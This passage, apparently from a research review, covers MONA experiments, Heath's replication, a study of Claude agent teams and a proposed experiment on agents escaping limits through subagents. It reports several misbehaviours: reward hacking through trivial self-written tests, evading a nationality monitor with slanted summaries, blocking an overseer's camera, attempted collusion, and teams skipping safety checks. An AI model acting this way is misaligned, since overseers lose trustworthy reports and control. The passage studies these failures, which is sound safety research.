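The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rated the tests for validity and correctness but ignored whether they covered the problem. The code's main score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it otherwise solved these problems too well for training to improve it.

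After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same correct test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, models with ordinary training earned more measured reward than MONA models, but their code did worse on tests the researchers had held back.

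In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

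MONA reached roughly that level. The model given ordinary training exceeded it and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English, the nationality whose applicants were rejected in the data. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while MONA's hardly changed.

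In the camera world, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent began doing so only at longer horizons. A safe horizon therefore depends on how many steps the shortest loophole takes, which a designer usually doesn't know.

Some training runs also started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA eliminated this behavior. This is good evidence that the method removes the reward for cheating rather than just keeping the agent from discovering how to cheat.

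### When another model finishes the plan

In a variation on the loan task that bears on subagents, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with a trial run. A fixed model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The MONA agent still optimized a single step, but it learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed model would decide by nationality. The plan again took two steps, but the agent carried out only the first, and the fixed model carried out the second.

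This experiment shows a trained system working through another decision-maker that its own restriction doesn't cover. It resembles Naiff and Goel's case of an agent that persuades a human to do the work. The agent didn't build the second model or choose to use it, however, so this isn't the escape Armstrong described.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues want approval to depend on what the overseer can predict and understand. Relying on a better forecaster can bring the problem back. If the overseer used a prediction market, for example, traders might notice the hint about nationality, expect a high reward and raise their forecast without anyone telling the overseer why.

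### What MONA gives up

Agents trained with MONA get less measured reward almost by definition. This helped in the coding task, where the measure was faulty, but it would hurt where the measure is sound and the overseer can't follow the agent's plan. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.

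If the approval for an action equals the value of letting an expert take over afterward, a perfectly optimized MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, so it can improve on imitation. Still, the researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can usually detect and correct those systems' cheating.

MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the coding task, the model could still read its tests and write code that returned the expected answers one by one. The method does not guarantee that the agent avoids longer loopholes either, since the first step of one may happen to score well for other reasons. Another experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion that MONA would prevent, but the agents trained that way tried colluding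 and then stopped.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the camera results against the data the original team released. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. The check confirms what the released data contain, but it isn't an independent full-scale training run.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval with learned classifiers, which are closer to what a real overseer would have. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. An agent that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat, so this result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

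### Teams that people assembled

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) bears on a related assumption, that a helper with the same training as its maker will show the same restraint. The study compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. It used five of Anthropic's Claude models.

One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and each patient cost $4,000 to treat or $500 to discharge. Even a program that treated only 27 of the sick patients, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would average $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how to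 trade them off.

Teams chose less safely than single agents, but the size of the gap varied by model and task. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, in which a news recommender had to balance page views against misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the others. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from its results on another task.

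Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. Across the five models, single agents' catch rate was about 24 points higher than teams'. The difference fell to about 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

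This explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where those behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap on only one model. The evidence also depends on labels that another language model assigned to the transcripts. That model had to support each label with a quotation, but it had access to the run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. With both changes, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task. The remedy also worked for most models on the recommender task, though Opus 4.6 teams remained about 8 points behind. On a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals,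 a similar combination worked best for Opus 4.1, which had a clear gap between teams and single agents.

People set up these teams and assigned each agent's work, so no agent started a helper to escape a limit. The experiment also set no numerical limit on single actions. The results are evidence about what happens after work is divided, but not about why an agent would divide it. They do weaken the idea that copying a safe agent's training into its helpers is enough to keep the group safe. In Nayebi's theorem, every spawned agent has the same safety scores, but the agents in these teams had the same training and still behaved less safely together than one agent did alone.

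### What a decisive experiment would need

To test directly whether an agent would escape a limit by building a subagent, researchers would have to put a measured limit on each step, give the agent the parts to build one, and compare the result with what happens when the limit applies to the whole policy. Armstrong's grid world would be a reasonable place to start because it is small enough to calculate the exact penalty for every action. In a larger world, the agent's attainable utility has to be estimated, and if the agent did harm, it could be hard to tell whether it had got around the penalty or the estimate was wrong.

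An agent might also build a helper just because helpers are useful, so the experiment needs runs without a limit, and runs in which the parts look the same but don't fit together. If agents build a working helper in 40% of runs without a limit, the limit is probably the reason if that share rises to 90% with one, but probably not if it rises only to 45%. The researchers should also measure what the agent and helper can do together, using a score that isn't part of the penalty. Otherwise a helper could go unnoticed, as it could have in SafeLife.

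The whole-policy limit should be as strict as the per-action limit, or the comparison would mean little. Researchers could match them by adjusting both limits until the agents earn the same reward in the world with the useless parts. The base policy should build the helper at a known, nonzero rate. If it does so in 1% of runs, a quantilizer that draws complete policies at q = 0.1 can do so in at most 10%, a prediction researchers can check. For an occupancy limit, the state has to include the helper's position, since otherwise the limit would cover only where the agent goes.

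The researchers could use the same world to test action splitting. They could let the agent make a change in either one large step or twenty small ones, and compare a cap on each step with a penalty summed over all steps. If nothing else in the world moves, the cap should push the agent toward small steps, while the summed penalty should give it no reason to prefer them.

If agents never build the helper, they may not have discovered how. Some runs should therefore start from a policy that already builds one, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the blocked camera. If that policy keeps building helpers when trained under the limit but stops when trained without it, the limit itself is rewarding delegation. The experiment would also need many runs, because even if no agent built a helper in 30 independent runs, the true rate could still be almost 10%.
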